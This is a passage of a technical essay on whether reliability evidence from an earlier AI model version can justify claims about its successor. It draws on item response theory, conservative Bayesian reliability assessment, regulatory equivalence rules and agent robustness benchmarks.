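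To describe such patterns, Luo and colleagues add a term to a simpler formula that leaves out discrimination:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b − d)

Here d is the distance between the model and the question on a map built from the results. Models close to a question do better on it than their ability alone would predict. In all ten trials, including the distances improved predictions of answers that the researchers had held back. But those answers came from models already on the map. A new model has to be tested on a good spread of questions before it can be placed there.

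Part of the pattern reflects only a habit of favoring one answer. On one set of 250 yes-or-no puzzles, a model called BgGPT got all 122 puzzles with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, as it would if it always answered "Yes". A model called Hebrew-Gemma had the opposite results, so both failed about half the time, but never on the same puzzle.

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) suggests that such habits and the way researchers run their tests explain much of what looks like shared gaps in knowledge. Ali looked for groups of questions that tend to come out right or wrong together. When one model answered the questions repeatedly, with fresh random numbers for each answer, the test detected no such groups in any of twelve experiments. Groups did appear when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples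 in the prompt.

Ali then gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions, moving the options to different letters. After overall ability, the largest pattern in the results followed the correct answer's letter rather than the question. This pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time and so appeared to know the questions whose answer was A. Kim and colleagues' agreement figures do not correct for letter preferences, so some of the matching wrong answers on the leaderboards may come from models favoring the same letter.

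When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in all four positions, little agreement between the models' errors remained, and most of it came from two pairs of successive releases, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. The statistical evidence for this remaining agreement is marginal, and Ali singled out those pairs after seeing the results. Still, it is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that models from the same first stage of training fail on nearly the same prompts. There may be a sound case for transfer from one release to the next, even if the case is weak for models in general.

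Ali's results also somewhat support the idea of a single ability, at least for exam questions, because one number per model explained most of what the letters did not. But the test would usually have missed a second ability half as strong as the first.

### Whether internal representations converge

Shared errors would be less surprising if different models came to process information in the same way. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". A representation is the set of numbers a network computes internally for a given input. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that representations become more similar as networks grow. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent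 Representations in Transducers* (2026) gives two of the reasons behind it: training tends to produce simple representations, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for one.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether similar representations go with similar reasoning, using 800 problems and 16 models from eight families. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment:

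CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of the two models' representations, with one row per problem and each column shifted to average zero. The symbol ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the problems form the same pattern in both models, apart from rotation and scale, and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

The models scored 0.875 in the earlier layers, before the point where Usama and Chang could detect from the representations whether the answer would be right, and 0.274 in the later layers. The models thus process a problem in similar ways at first and diverge as they produce an answer.

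Even if the hypothesis is correct, similarity on this measure is not a reason to expect two models to get the same questions wrong. Similarity was higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those most models solved (0.830), but it was also higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). Untrained networks with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high score may mostly reflect the networks' shared design.

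The text that models write is a better clue. Tieman and Markou compressed two models' answers to open-ended prompts together and measured how much smaller the answers became, which depends on how many patterns of wording they share. The pairs with the most similar text had about twice the excess of shared errors on unrelated tests as the least similar pairs (0.167 against 0.086). The association is fairly weak, but outsiders could use this comparison as a rough guide when they do not know whether a new version is a light update or a new network.

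### Shared hard cases and failure rates

Even on the most favourable reading, where item difficulties are exactly the same for an old model and a new one, their failure rates can be very different. For example, the old model might have an ability of 2 and the new one an ability of 4, and the work might consist of easy cases with a difficulty of −2 and hard cases with a difficulty of 2, all with a discrimination of 1.

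| Failure rate | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy case | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| Hard case | 50% | 12% |
| Test in which half the cases are hard | 26% | 6% |
| Work in which 1% of cases are hard | 2.3% | 0.36% |

The same cases are hard for both models, but the new one fails about a quarter as often on the test and a sixth as often at work. A developer who assumed that the new model fails as often as the old one would overestimate its failure rate here, but would underestimate it if the new version were a cheaper and less able model.

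A model's error rate depends as much on the mix of cases as on the model. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, point out that a benchmark score is an average over whatever difficulties its questions have. They estimated those difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks. In ten of them, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the whole difficulty range to be spread evenly from easiest to hardest. There is also no reason to think that the cases in a particular job are spread evenly.

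When the same cases are difficult for different models, developers know which to test first and need fewer questions to estimate a new model's ability. They still have to test the new model to learn its ability, which they usually intend to change between versions, whereas employers keep operators' abilities within a fairly narrow range.

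## The case for carrying evidence forward at a discount

Engineers who replace a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown software face much the same problem as a developer with a new model version. The old software has worked for years and the new software should be better, but nobody can observe the new software for years before relying on it. Researchers at City, University of London have worked out a position between discarding the old record and applying it unchanged. They count the old record only to the extent that one can justify believing the new system is no worse.

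One measure of reliability is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails the next time it has to act. For a shutdown system, a demand is a dangerous event that should trigger a shutdown. For a language model, a demand could be a request to copy a dose from a medical record.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor gives a probability to every possible failure rate before testing and adjusts those probabilities as results come in. Few people can honestly supply such a complete starting belief. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. The method then uses the complete starting belief that fits this statement and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion about the new system.

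### Doubt about the comparison

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) begins with a simple case. The assessor knows that the old system's probability of failure on demand is p, and has confidence c that the new system's is p or less.

With probability c, then, the new system fails at a rate of p at most. With probability 1 − c it is worse than the old one, and because the assessor has said nothing about how much worse, it might fail every time. The expected probability of failure can therefore be as high as:

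c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

Suppose the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 95% confident that the new one is at least as reliable. The bound is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05, or about 0.051. This is about 51 times the old failure rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. A better record for the old system would hardly lower the bound. If the old system failed only once in a million demands, the bound would still be about 0.05.

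To lower the bound to 0.01, the assessor needs a confidence of 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The bound is never lower than 1 − c, so an assessor who wants to claim a failure rate of one in 1,000 without testing the new system must have a doubt of less than one in 1,000 about the comparison. Even complete certainty only lowers the bound to p, because "no worse" allows the new system to be exactly as bad as the old one.

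### What a few tests add

A system that fails every time is easy to detect, so a few successful tests improve the bound enormously. Suppose the new system passes n tests without a failure, and let z be its probability of failure if it is worse than the old one. The expected probability of failure is then:

[c × p(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c) × z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [c(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − z)ⁿ]

The conservative assessor uses whichever z makes this largest. With no tests, z is 1, which gives the earlier bound. After ten passed tests, z is about 0.09, because a system with that failure rate still has a better than one-in-three chance of passing all ten. The bound in the example falls from 0.051 to 0.0028.

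In practice an assessor won't know p exactly. Littlewood and colleagues therefore also consider an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001. The bounds are then as follows:

| Failure-free tests of the new system | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
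| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

The old record helps most when an assessor can run only a few tests. Without it, an assessor who considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely would expect a failure probability of 1/(n + 2) after n tests without a failure. That is 0.083 after ten tests and 0.001 after 1,000. With c at 0.9, the old record lowers the first figure about sixteenfold, to 0.0051, but doesn't improve the second. Without the record, it would take about 190 failure-free tests to reach 0.0051, rather than ten. This difference saves a lot of time for a developer whose trials each take a model several hours.

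The bound never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor has said only that the old system's failure probability is probably 0.001 or less. In the worst case, both systems have a failure probability of exactly 0.001. To lower the bound further, the assessor has to say more about how good the old system might be. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of having no faults, with c still at 0.9, then 10,000 failure-free tests bring the bound down to 0.000037.

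Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, suggest that a claim that software is perfect can rest on a design so simple that its makers had a real chance of getting everything right. It is hard to see how this could apply to a language model that has billions of weights and makes mistakes its developers already know about.

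Discounting old evidence conservatively can also require more tests than ignoring it. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor has a complete set of beliefs about the old system, but c is only 0.9. Supporting a failure probability of 0.000114 then takes 100,000 failure-free tests, while a conventional calculation that ignores the old system needs about 40,000 to support the same figure with 99% confidence. When c is 1, however, 100,000 tests support a claim that would conventionally take 175,000. For very low failure rates, a moderately trusted record may therefore not be worth using.

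### Why the old system's record is an optimistic starting point

Littlewood and colleagues prove that an assessor who is certain that a new system is better than the old one will still get an optimistic result by starting from beliefs about the old system and updating them with the new system's test results. The method seems cautious because beliefs about the old system should be too pessimistic for the new one.

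Suppose, for example, that the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail 10% of the time. If the assessor starts with the same beliefs about the new system, its expected failure probability is 0.05. After 50 failure-free tests, this falls to 0.0005, because a system that fails 10% of the time would almost certainly have failed at least once.

But the new system might fail 2% of the time in the case where the old one fails 10% of the time. This makes it better than the old system, and its expected failure probability before testing is only 0.01. But tests are also more likely to miss the rarer failures. A system that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 50 tests, so the new system's expected failure probability after passing them is 0.0053, ten times the figure from the shortcut.

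The gap widens with more testing. For one set of beliefs about the old system, with an average failure probability of 0.001, the results are:

| Failure-free tests | Starting from beliefs about the old system | Worst case if the new system is certainly no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00047 | 0.00050 |
| 10,000 | 0.00008 | 0.00014 |
| 100,000 | 0.000009 | 0.000026 |

The error is negligible after 1,000 tests and about a factor of three after 100,000. A factor of three is small by the standards of human reliability analysis, but it would matter more to a regulator who had set a limit of one failure in 100,000, because the shortcut puts the new system just inside that limit and the worst case puts it well outside.

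### What counts as evidence of improvement

So much depends on c that its value needs to be justified. Littlewood and colleagues chose their values only as illustrations and knew of no real assessment that had put a number on c. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes six situations in which an engineer could reasonably claim that reliability is no worse than before. Some involve a new system and others a new place of use, and the same mathematics applies to both.

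| Evidence | Why some doubt remains |
|---|---|
| Better methods and staff produced the new system, to the same specification | The methods are better in general, but this may be an unusually poor product of them |
| Engineers removed known defects and left everything else alone | Repairs sometimes introduce new faults |
| The new system is the old one plus an independent safety monitor | Extra safety parts have occasionally made systems less reliable |
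| The system did well in tests with more of the inputs that strain its hardware than real use contains | The testers may be wrong about which inputs are hard |
| The system did well in tests with more of the inputs that tend to reveal software faults | The tendency comes from earlier systems and holds only on average |
| A standard component with a good record moves to a place with fewer difficult inputs | It may still do worse there, perhaps much worse |

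Salako and colleagues say that confidence in a repair should depend on how often repairs of that kind have made things worse. The argument is stronger for the safety monitor. If the monitor can only add shutdowns that the old system would have missed, every failure of the new system is also a failure of the old one, so the new system is no worse whatever the old failure rate was.

They also found that confidence in an improvement does not always help. In one example, a company has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants to use it in another. It is 90% confident that the car meets a very strict safety target in each city, and wants to be 95% confident of no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers. Without the first city's record, reaching that 95% confidence would take about 75 million miles without a fatality. Raising the confidence that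 the second city is no more dangerous than the first does not change the required mileage until that confidence exceeds the 90% confidence that the car meets the strict target.

Once the company has driven roughly 500 million miles in the first city without a fatality, further safe miles there actually make the conservative conclusion about the second city worse. This happens because the stated beliefs allow the possibility that the car is nearly perfect in one city and slightly too dangerous in the other, and further success in the first city makes this possibility more likely. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find the possibility absurd. They advise the assessor to check whether the evidence supports a further belief that would rule it out, but not to dismiss it just because the result is unwelcome.

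### Finding a value of c for a retrained model

When a programmer corrects a line of code, most of the program stays the same, and the programmer can say which fault was fixed. Retraining a language model changes weights that contribute to many different answers, so it can break answers that were right before, and it doesn't produce a list of the faults it fixed. The argument from repairs therefore hardly applies to retraining, even if the developer retrained the model because of a particular kind of error.

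The argument from better methods is more natural, since developers do improve their data and training. But it depends on a history of upgrades that rarely made performance worse on the same work. Newer versions did not consistently grade search results better than older ones. If the developer began by considering every success rate for upgrades equally likely, even 20 improvements in a row would support a c of only about 0.95, well short of the 0.991 in the earlier example.

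A developer can also compare the two versions directly by running both on the same cases. Suppose exactly one version is right in 25 of the cases, the new one in 20 and the old one in 5. If the developer had no earlier reason to favour either, the probability that the new version is at least as reliable on such cases is about 0.999.

Comparing the two versions on the same cases takes a very large test when failures are rare. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases, exactly one of them will be right on at most about two cases in 1,000, so finding 25 such cases would take 12,500 cases or more. A test that large would measure the new version's failure rate well enough without the old record. The developer could use harder cases to find differences sooner, but would then have to assume that a version that does better on hard cases does no worse on easy ones. That assumption is risky because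 models with the same overall ability often fail on different questions.

A company could also keep the old system and add the new version to it, as with the safety monitor. It could run both versions on every case, accept an answer when they agree, and send disagreements to staff. If the staff resolve these correctly, the combined system fails only where both versions give the same wrong answer, and the old version would have failed there anyway. The company can then put c close to 1 without knowing how the new version was trained, but it has to pay for two models and for staff time on every disagreement.

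Finally, a developer could make a weaker claim, for example that the new version is at most ten times as likely to fail as the old one. The same reasoning gives a bound of c × 10p + (1 − c). With p at 0.001 and 99.9% confidence in the weaker claim, the bound is about 0.011. The developer still needs at least as much confidence as before, but it may be easier to justify because the claim is weaker.

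A claim like this has some support for a trained replacement operator, since even the students in the simulator experiments were on average well within a factor of ten of the licensed operators. But it can easily be false for a model update. In the earlier example of a model that copies doses, an update raised the failure rate at least twentyfold.

### Records of several systems, and of failures

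A developer with a good record over many products can argue that its methods work. Zhao and colleagues express this argument mathematically by treating each system as a random output of one development process. They ask how often the process produces a system that will never fail.

In the simplest example, an assessor starts with a 5% doubt that at least 90% of the systems are perfect, and assumes that any imperfect one fails once in 1,000 demands. If ten earlier systems have each handled 10,000 demands without failing, the doubt falls to 2.1%. Giving each of the ten a hundred times as many demands doesn't reduce it further. If 50 systems have each handled 10,000 demands without failing, the doubt falls to 0.05%.

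The extra demands are useless here because an imperfect system would almost certainly have failed within the first 10,000. The assessor already knows that all ten systems are perfect, and can learn more about the process only by seeing more systems it has produced. But if an imperfect system fails only once in a million demands, raising the number of demands for each of 50 systems from 10,000 to a million cuts the doubt from 4.8% to 0.3%.

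Running more tests on one AI version cannot make up for having tested only a few versions when predicting how reliable the next one will be. The illustration also assumes that the same process produced all the systems, which is a large assumption when developers change their training methods between versions.

Sometimes the old record contains a failure that the developer has since tried to correct. Littlewood and Wright showed that keeping all the old results, including the failure, and assuming that the correction changed nothing is more conservative than discarding those results and testing again from zero, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025).

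Suppose an assessor wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands, and initially considers every failure probability equally likely. The assessor needs a record of 4,602 demands if the software has never failed, 9,229 if it has failed once, and 13,855 if it has failed twice. When Salako and Muhammad replaced the complete starting belief with one set of partial beliefs consistent with it, and took the worst case, the numbers rose to 46,861, 52,320 and 75,760.

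So a developer is not being cautious if they retrain a model after finding a serious failure and then count only the new version's successes. Even assuming that retraining changed nothing may be too optimistic, because retraining can make other failures more common. These calculations also treat each demand as an independent trial, and Salako and Muhammad note that small departures from independence can matter a lot. Test questions for language models often come in groups of similar items, so successes on them may be weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes.

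### Four rules for changed systems

Regulators and standards bodies have had to decide when a product's old record may still count after the product changes. None of the four rules here requires a value of c, but they differ in how close to 1 it would have to be for the old record to count.

| Rule | What is compared | When the old evidence counts |
|---|---|---|
| "Proven in use", in the IEC 61508 standard for safety-related electronics | A component and its own earlier service | The component is the same and so is its use, or analysis and tests cover the differences in use |
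| "Globally at least equivalent", for French railways | A railway system before and after a change | Safety is at least equivalent to what it was |
| "Substantial equivalence", for US medical devices | A new device and one already on the market | The maker demonstrates the equivalence |
| "Similarly safe or safer", in the EU's code for general-purpose AI | A new model and one that has already met the code | The developer shows that the new model is comparably safe |

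IEC 61508 is the strictest of these standards. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) describes the usual situation, in which a user wants to keep a familiar component that nobody has assessed under the standard. Salako and colleagues summarise the requirement for a proven-in-use claim as an identical system under identical conditions of use. The requirement on conditions of use is slightly looser than their summary suggests. Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software* explains that a claim can draw on analysis and testing where the earlier conditions were different.

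A current IEC technical specification (2016) further limits such claims for existing software to the two lowest of the standard's four safety levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table in which the higher of these two levels covers failure probabilities between 0.001 and 0.01. Software needs a history of 3,000 demands without a failure to qualify for that level with 95% confidence. A retrained model is not the same system as its predecessor, so it could not use its predecessor's history at all.

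Salako and colleagues consider it wasteful to discard evidence from earlier versions. They accept that a small change can drastically reduce reliability, but say that it rarely does. Daniels and Tudor argue instead that a reliability claim holds only for the version tested, and that a new release requires a new experiment. In their example, a program that counts its own runs works 65,535 times in a row, then fails on the next run because the counter overflows. They add that aviation guidelines do not accept failure rates for software in the way that IEC 61508 does.

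The counter has limited relevance to a model that answers each request afresh, but more to one that works for hours on a single task and accumulates notes and files. The disagreement about changed software is narrower than it first appears, because Daniels and Tudor would let a tester keep earlier data if there is a good reason why the change does not invalidate them, and c measures how good that reason is.

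Under the French and American rules, a product must be compared with an earlier one but need not be identical to it. As Littlewood and colleagues described them in 2020, French law requires a changed railway system to be "globally" at least as safe as before, and the US Food and Drug Administration offers simplified approval to a device that is substantially equivalent to an existing one. "Globally" seems to mean that a railway may accept a new hazard if it removes a larger one. An AI developer could meet such a rule with an update that fixes more cases than it breaks, although users who depended on the broken cases would be worse off.

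Both rules also allow a chain of comparisons, in which each product only has to match the one before, so doubt can build up. If a developer is 95% confident at each of ten steps that the new version is no worse than the previous one, the confidence that the last version is no worse than the first could be as low as 50%.

The EU's rule is the only one of the four written for AI models. It is in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter concerns large-scale risks more than ordinary errors. Its drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page.

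A chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to do a full risk assessment before it releases a model, but the company need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at points they set in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or computation. This is close to the approach of Littlewood and colleagues, in which an old record plus a few new tests can replace a long new trial.

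Companies must also bring in independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the company has already shown that the model is similarly safe, or it could not find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Companies also don't have to publish summaries of their safety documents for similarly safe models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

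The exemption is only as good as the comparison behind it. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says that the judgement rests partly on comparable benchmark performance. Comparable scores are reasonable evidence that a new model is no more capable than the old one, which matters for risks that grow with capability. But they are much weaker evidence about rare errors, because a benchmark of a few thousand questions cannot show that two models have the same failure rate when that rate is one in 100,000.

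Under the code, evidence of danger carries over more easily than evidence of safety. A company must review its whole safety framework if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, and Samwald and colleagues include serious incidents with "similar models" among the possible reasons. A rival's accident can therefore oblige a company to look again at its own models, but the company must still assess them even if its rivals have gone years without an accident.

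## Whether the same conditions raise error rates in successive models

A developer that can't assume a new version fails as often as the old one may still be able to reuse some of the old evidence. Human reliability analysts do this when they apply the effect of interruptions on computer users to plant operators. They reuse the weight, which is the ratio of the error rate with interruptions to the rate without them, but not the computer users' base rate. A developer could similarly measure how often a new version fails under ordinary conditions, then multiply that rate by weights measured on its predecessor, instead of testing every bad condition again.

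Whether this works depends on how stable the weights are between versions. If they stay roughly the same size, developers can transfer them as numbers, much as the NRC does for people. If a condition raises error rates in every version, but by varying amounts, developers can use old tests to choose which conditions to test, but not to predict how much each will raise the error rate. If a condition that harms one version often makes no difference to the next, AI models have no performance-influencing factors in the sense that people do, and there is a much stronger case for testing each version afresh.

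### Fifteen models under changed conditions

The most useful measurements concern agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and handles simulated customers' requests for refunds or new flights. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found mistakes in the other 24.

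Each model attempted every task five times in its original form. The researchers then changed one condition at a time. They had another model reword each task in five ways without changing its meaning, they made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, and they altered the format of the data the tools returned.

They calculated twelve measures from the results, in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency covers whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow the same steps and cost the same. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 if the model succeeds on five out of five attempts, 0.36 if it succeeds on four, and 1 again if it fails on all five. Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that a model keeps when conditions change. Predictability depends on whether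 the model's stated confidence matches its results. Safety depends on how often and how badly it breaks rules, for example by refunding the wrong amount.

The overall reliability score, which averages the first three groups and keeps safety separate, has risen slowly. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the models' average accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but their reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The score also depends on the task. Princeton's *Agent* entry for GPT-5.5 lists 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on the airline tasks.

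Rabanser and colleagues regard the slow progress as a problem for the whole industry. It partly helps anyone forecasting the next version's behaviour, because a profile that has barely changed in two years is a fair guide to the next release. Error rates may still have changed a lot, since a score that rewards a model for failing consistently can stay level while the model gets many more tasks right.

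The models also varied widely in their robustness to rewording, which the average does not show. On GAIA, the 15 models kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy when the researchers reworded the tasks. With faulty tools, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95%. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems a more serious obstacle than different wording.

### Rewording from one version to the next

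The published robustness figures are ratios of accuracy, while human reliability analysis uses ratios of error rates. If A is a model's normal accuracy and R the share of it that the model keeps, the weight is:

(1 − A × R) / (1 − A)

Gemini 3.1 Pro normally gets 76.2% of GAIA right and keeps 86% of that accuracy after rewording. Its error rate therefore rises from 23.8% to 34.5%, which gives rewording a weight of 1.45.

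An odds ratio can also express the effect, where the odds of an error are the error rate divided by the success rate. In item response theory, adding a fixed amount to a question's difficulty multiplies the odds of an error by the same number for every model, however able. If rewording makes tasks harder by a fixed amount, the odds ratio should stay the same after an upgrade, even though the error ratio changes.

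The following figures compare older and newer versions from the same product lines. The Gemini figures come from Princeton's *Provider* listing for Google. The figures for OpenAI's models come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Benchmark* table for GAIA. GPT-5.2's GAIA figures are calculated from its airline results and its average over both task sets.

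| Tasks and versions | Old version's errors, original → reworded | New version's errors, original → reworded | Error ratio, old → new | Odds ratio, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 47.5% → 57.0% | 23.8% → 34.5% | 1.20 → 1.45 | 1.46 → 1.68 |
| GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash | 53.3% → 67.8% | 20.8% → 30.3% | 1.27 → 1.46 | 1.84 → 1.66 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 | 66.8% → 75.8% | 37.2% → 42.9% | 1.13 → 1.15 | 1.55 → 1.27 |
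| Airline, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 28.2% → 43.3% | 17.9% → 31.0% | 1.53 → 1.73 | 1.94 → 2.06 |
| Airline, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash | 41.0% → 51.0% | 19.2% → 25.7% | 1.24 → 1.34 | 1.50 → 1.45 |
| Airline, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 | 39.7% → 47.4% | 20.5% → 20.5% | 1.19 → 1.00 | 1.37 → 1.00 |
| Airline with all 50 tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 68.0% → 72.8% | 52.8% → 58.5% | 1.07 → 1.11 | 1.26 → 1.26 |
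| Airline with all 50 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro | 47.2% → 51.4% | 41.2% → 46.5% | 1.09 → 1.13 | 1.18 → 1.24 |

Rewording seems to affect successive versions in the same direction. It made errors more common in every version here except GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks. Princeton caps R at 1, so the figures can't show whether rewording ever helped, but on GAIA 14 of the 15 models lost accuracy.

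The size of the effect is less consistent between versions. In all six Gemini pairs, the error ratio is higher for the newer version. A higher ratio does not mean that the newer version loses more of its accuracy to rewording. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 86% of its accuracy, while 2.5 Pro kept 82%. The newer model makes far fewer errors to begin with, so a smaller loss of accuracy is a larger proportional increase in errors. For this reason alone, weights measured on an old version will tend to understate the effect on a better one.

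On the odds scale, the Gemini weights are fairly stable, with no change larger than about 15% and no consistent trend. This fits the idea of a fixed added difficulty. It also supports the proposal by Baweja and colleagues to pass human error estimates through an S-shaped curve, which is similar to working with odds. But the odds ratios for OpenAI's models fell by 18% and 27%, so the scale that suits one developer's models doesn't necessarily suit another's.

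An older model's weight for rewording helps forecast its successor's error rate. If a developer multiplied Gemini 3.1 Pro's normal error rate on GAIA, 23.8%, by the 2.5 Pro weight of 1.20, the forecast would be 28.5%, compared with a true rate of 34.5%. Across the eight pairs, such forecasts miss by at most 20%, while forecasts that ignore rewording miss by up to 42%. But every weight here is below 2, so even a forecast that ignores rewording falls within a factor of two of the true rate, and that level of accuracy is not evidence that the old weights are useful.

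Some of the variation is noise. With only 26 tasks, each one counts for almost 4 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's weight of 1.73 on the airline tasks has a standard error of roughly 0.25, estimated from how much its results varied between identical attempts. That error is larger than the change from 2.5 Pro. GAIA has six times as many tasks, and the weight's rise from 1.20 to 1.45 there is too large for this kind of noise to explain.

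A bigger obstacle to transfer is that the same version has different weights on different tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error ratio was 1.20 on GAIA, 1.53 on the 26 airline tasks and 1.09 on the full set of 50. The ratio for the 26 tasks differs from the other two by 0.33 and 0.44, more than any error ratio in the table changed between versions. A developer will often get a better weight from an older version on the same work than from the current version on other work. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the type of work matters because a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few valid actions, while an agent that reads a web question slightly differently may start a different search and build on the misunderstanding.

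A newer version can also handle rewording worse than its predecessor. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows no loss of accuracy from rewording. According to Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the successor lost about a quarter of its accuracy when tasks were reworded, and its error rate rose from 57.7% to 68.8%. The second result comes from an earlier edition of the tracker. Claude 3 Haiku also solved only a fifth of the tasks in any wording, so it had little accuracy to lose. I am still wary of any claim that newer versions always handle rewording better.

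### Ten ways of asking for the same thing

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of rewording. It used 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as "at least 400 words". Each prompt had nine variants: three reworded, three with an extra request, and three with a slightly different requirement or task. A model passed only if it satisfied the original prompt and all nine variants.

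GPT-5 got 95.9% of the original prompts right but passed all ten in 78.4% of cases, a relative decline of 18.3% and the smallest among 46 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell by 54.7%, and a small Qwen model's by 61.8%.

Passing ten prompts is harder than passing one, even if the variants are no harder than the original, so these declines do not measure how much rewording raises the error rate. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It did better than that because its failures cluster on particular requirements.

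The results for pairs of prompts come closer to giving a weight for rewording. GPT-5 failed 4.1% of the original prompts, and it satisfied both the original and one reworded version in 93.3% of cases. It therefore failed the reworded version between 2.6% and 6.7% of the time, depending on how often it failed both. Rewording could have had any effect from lowering GPT-5's error rate by more than a third to raising it by more than half.

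The comparison of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 has the same limitation. At 70 billion weights, Llama 3.3 passed all ten prompts in 71.0% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 57.1%. Dong and colleagues attribute this gap to training methods. The gap is two or three times as wide as on the original prompts, but requiring a model to pass all ten would widen almost any gap.

An experiment on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters provides better evidence that training affects sensitivity to wording. Dong and colleagues trained one copy on variants similar to those in the test and another on general instructions. The first copy's score on the ten-prompt test rose steadily, while the second's declined slightly. The run took 312 training steps, a tiny amount of post-training. If so little training can change how a model responds to rewording, a light update may make an old weight obsolete even when most of the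 network is unchanged.

Some effects are also too irregular for a weight to describe. Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for responses of different lengths, varying the word limit in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many successes into failures. Human error methods assume that similar conditions have similar effects, so an analyst using them could treat these two limits as the same condition, even though the model's results could differ greatly between them.

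### Extra requests and longer inputs

One kind of variant in the same study resembles irrelevant material. It adds a request that doesn't conflict with the original, such as leaving a blank line between paragraphs. The grading program checks only the original requirement, so a model fails only if the addition causes it to miss that requirement.

It is possible to compare these additions with plain rewording, because each kind has three variants per prompt. The figures here are the shares of cases in which a model failed the original prompt or at least one of the three variants:

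| Model | Reworded variants | Variants with an extra request | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 59.0% | 1.14 |
| GPT-5 | 9.6% | 13.5% | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.1% | 20.0% | 1.80 |

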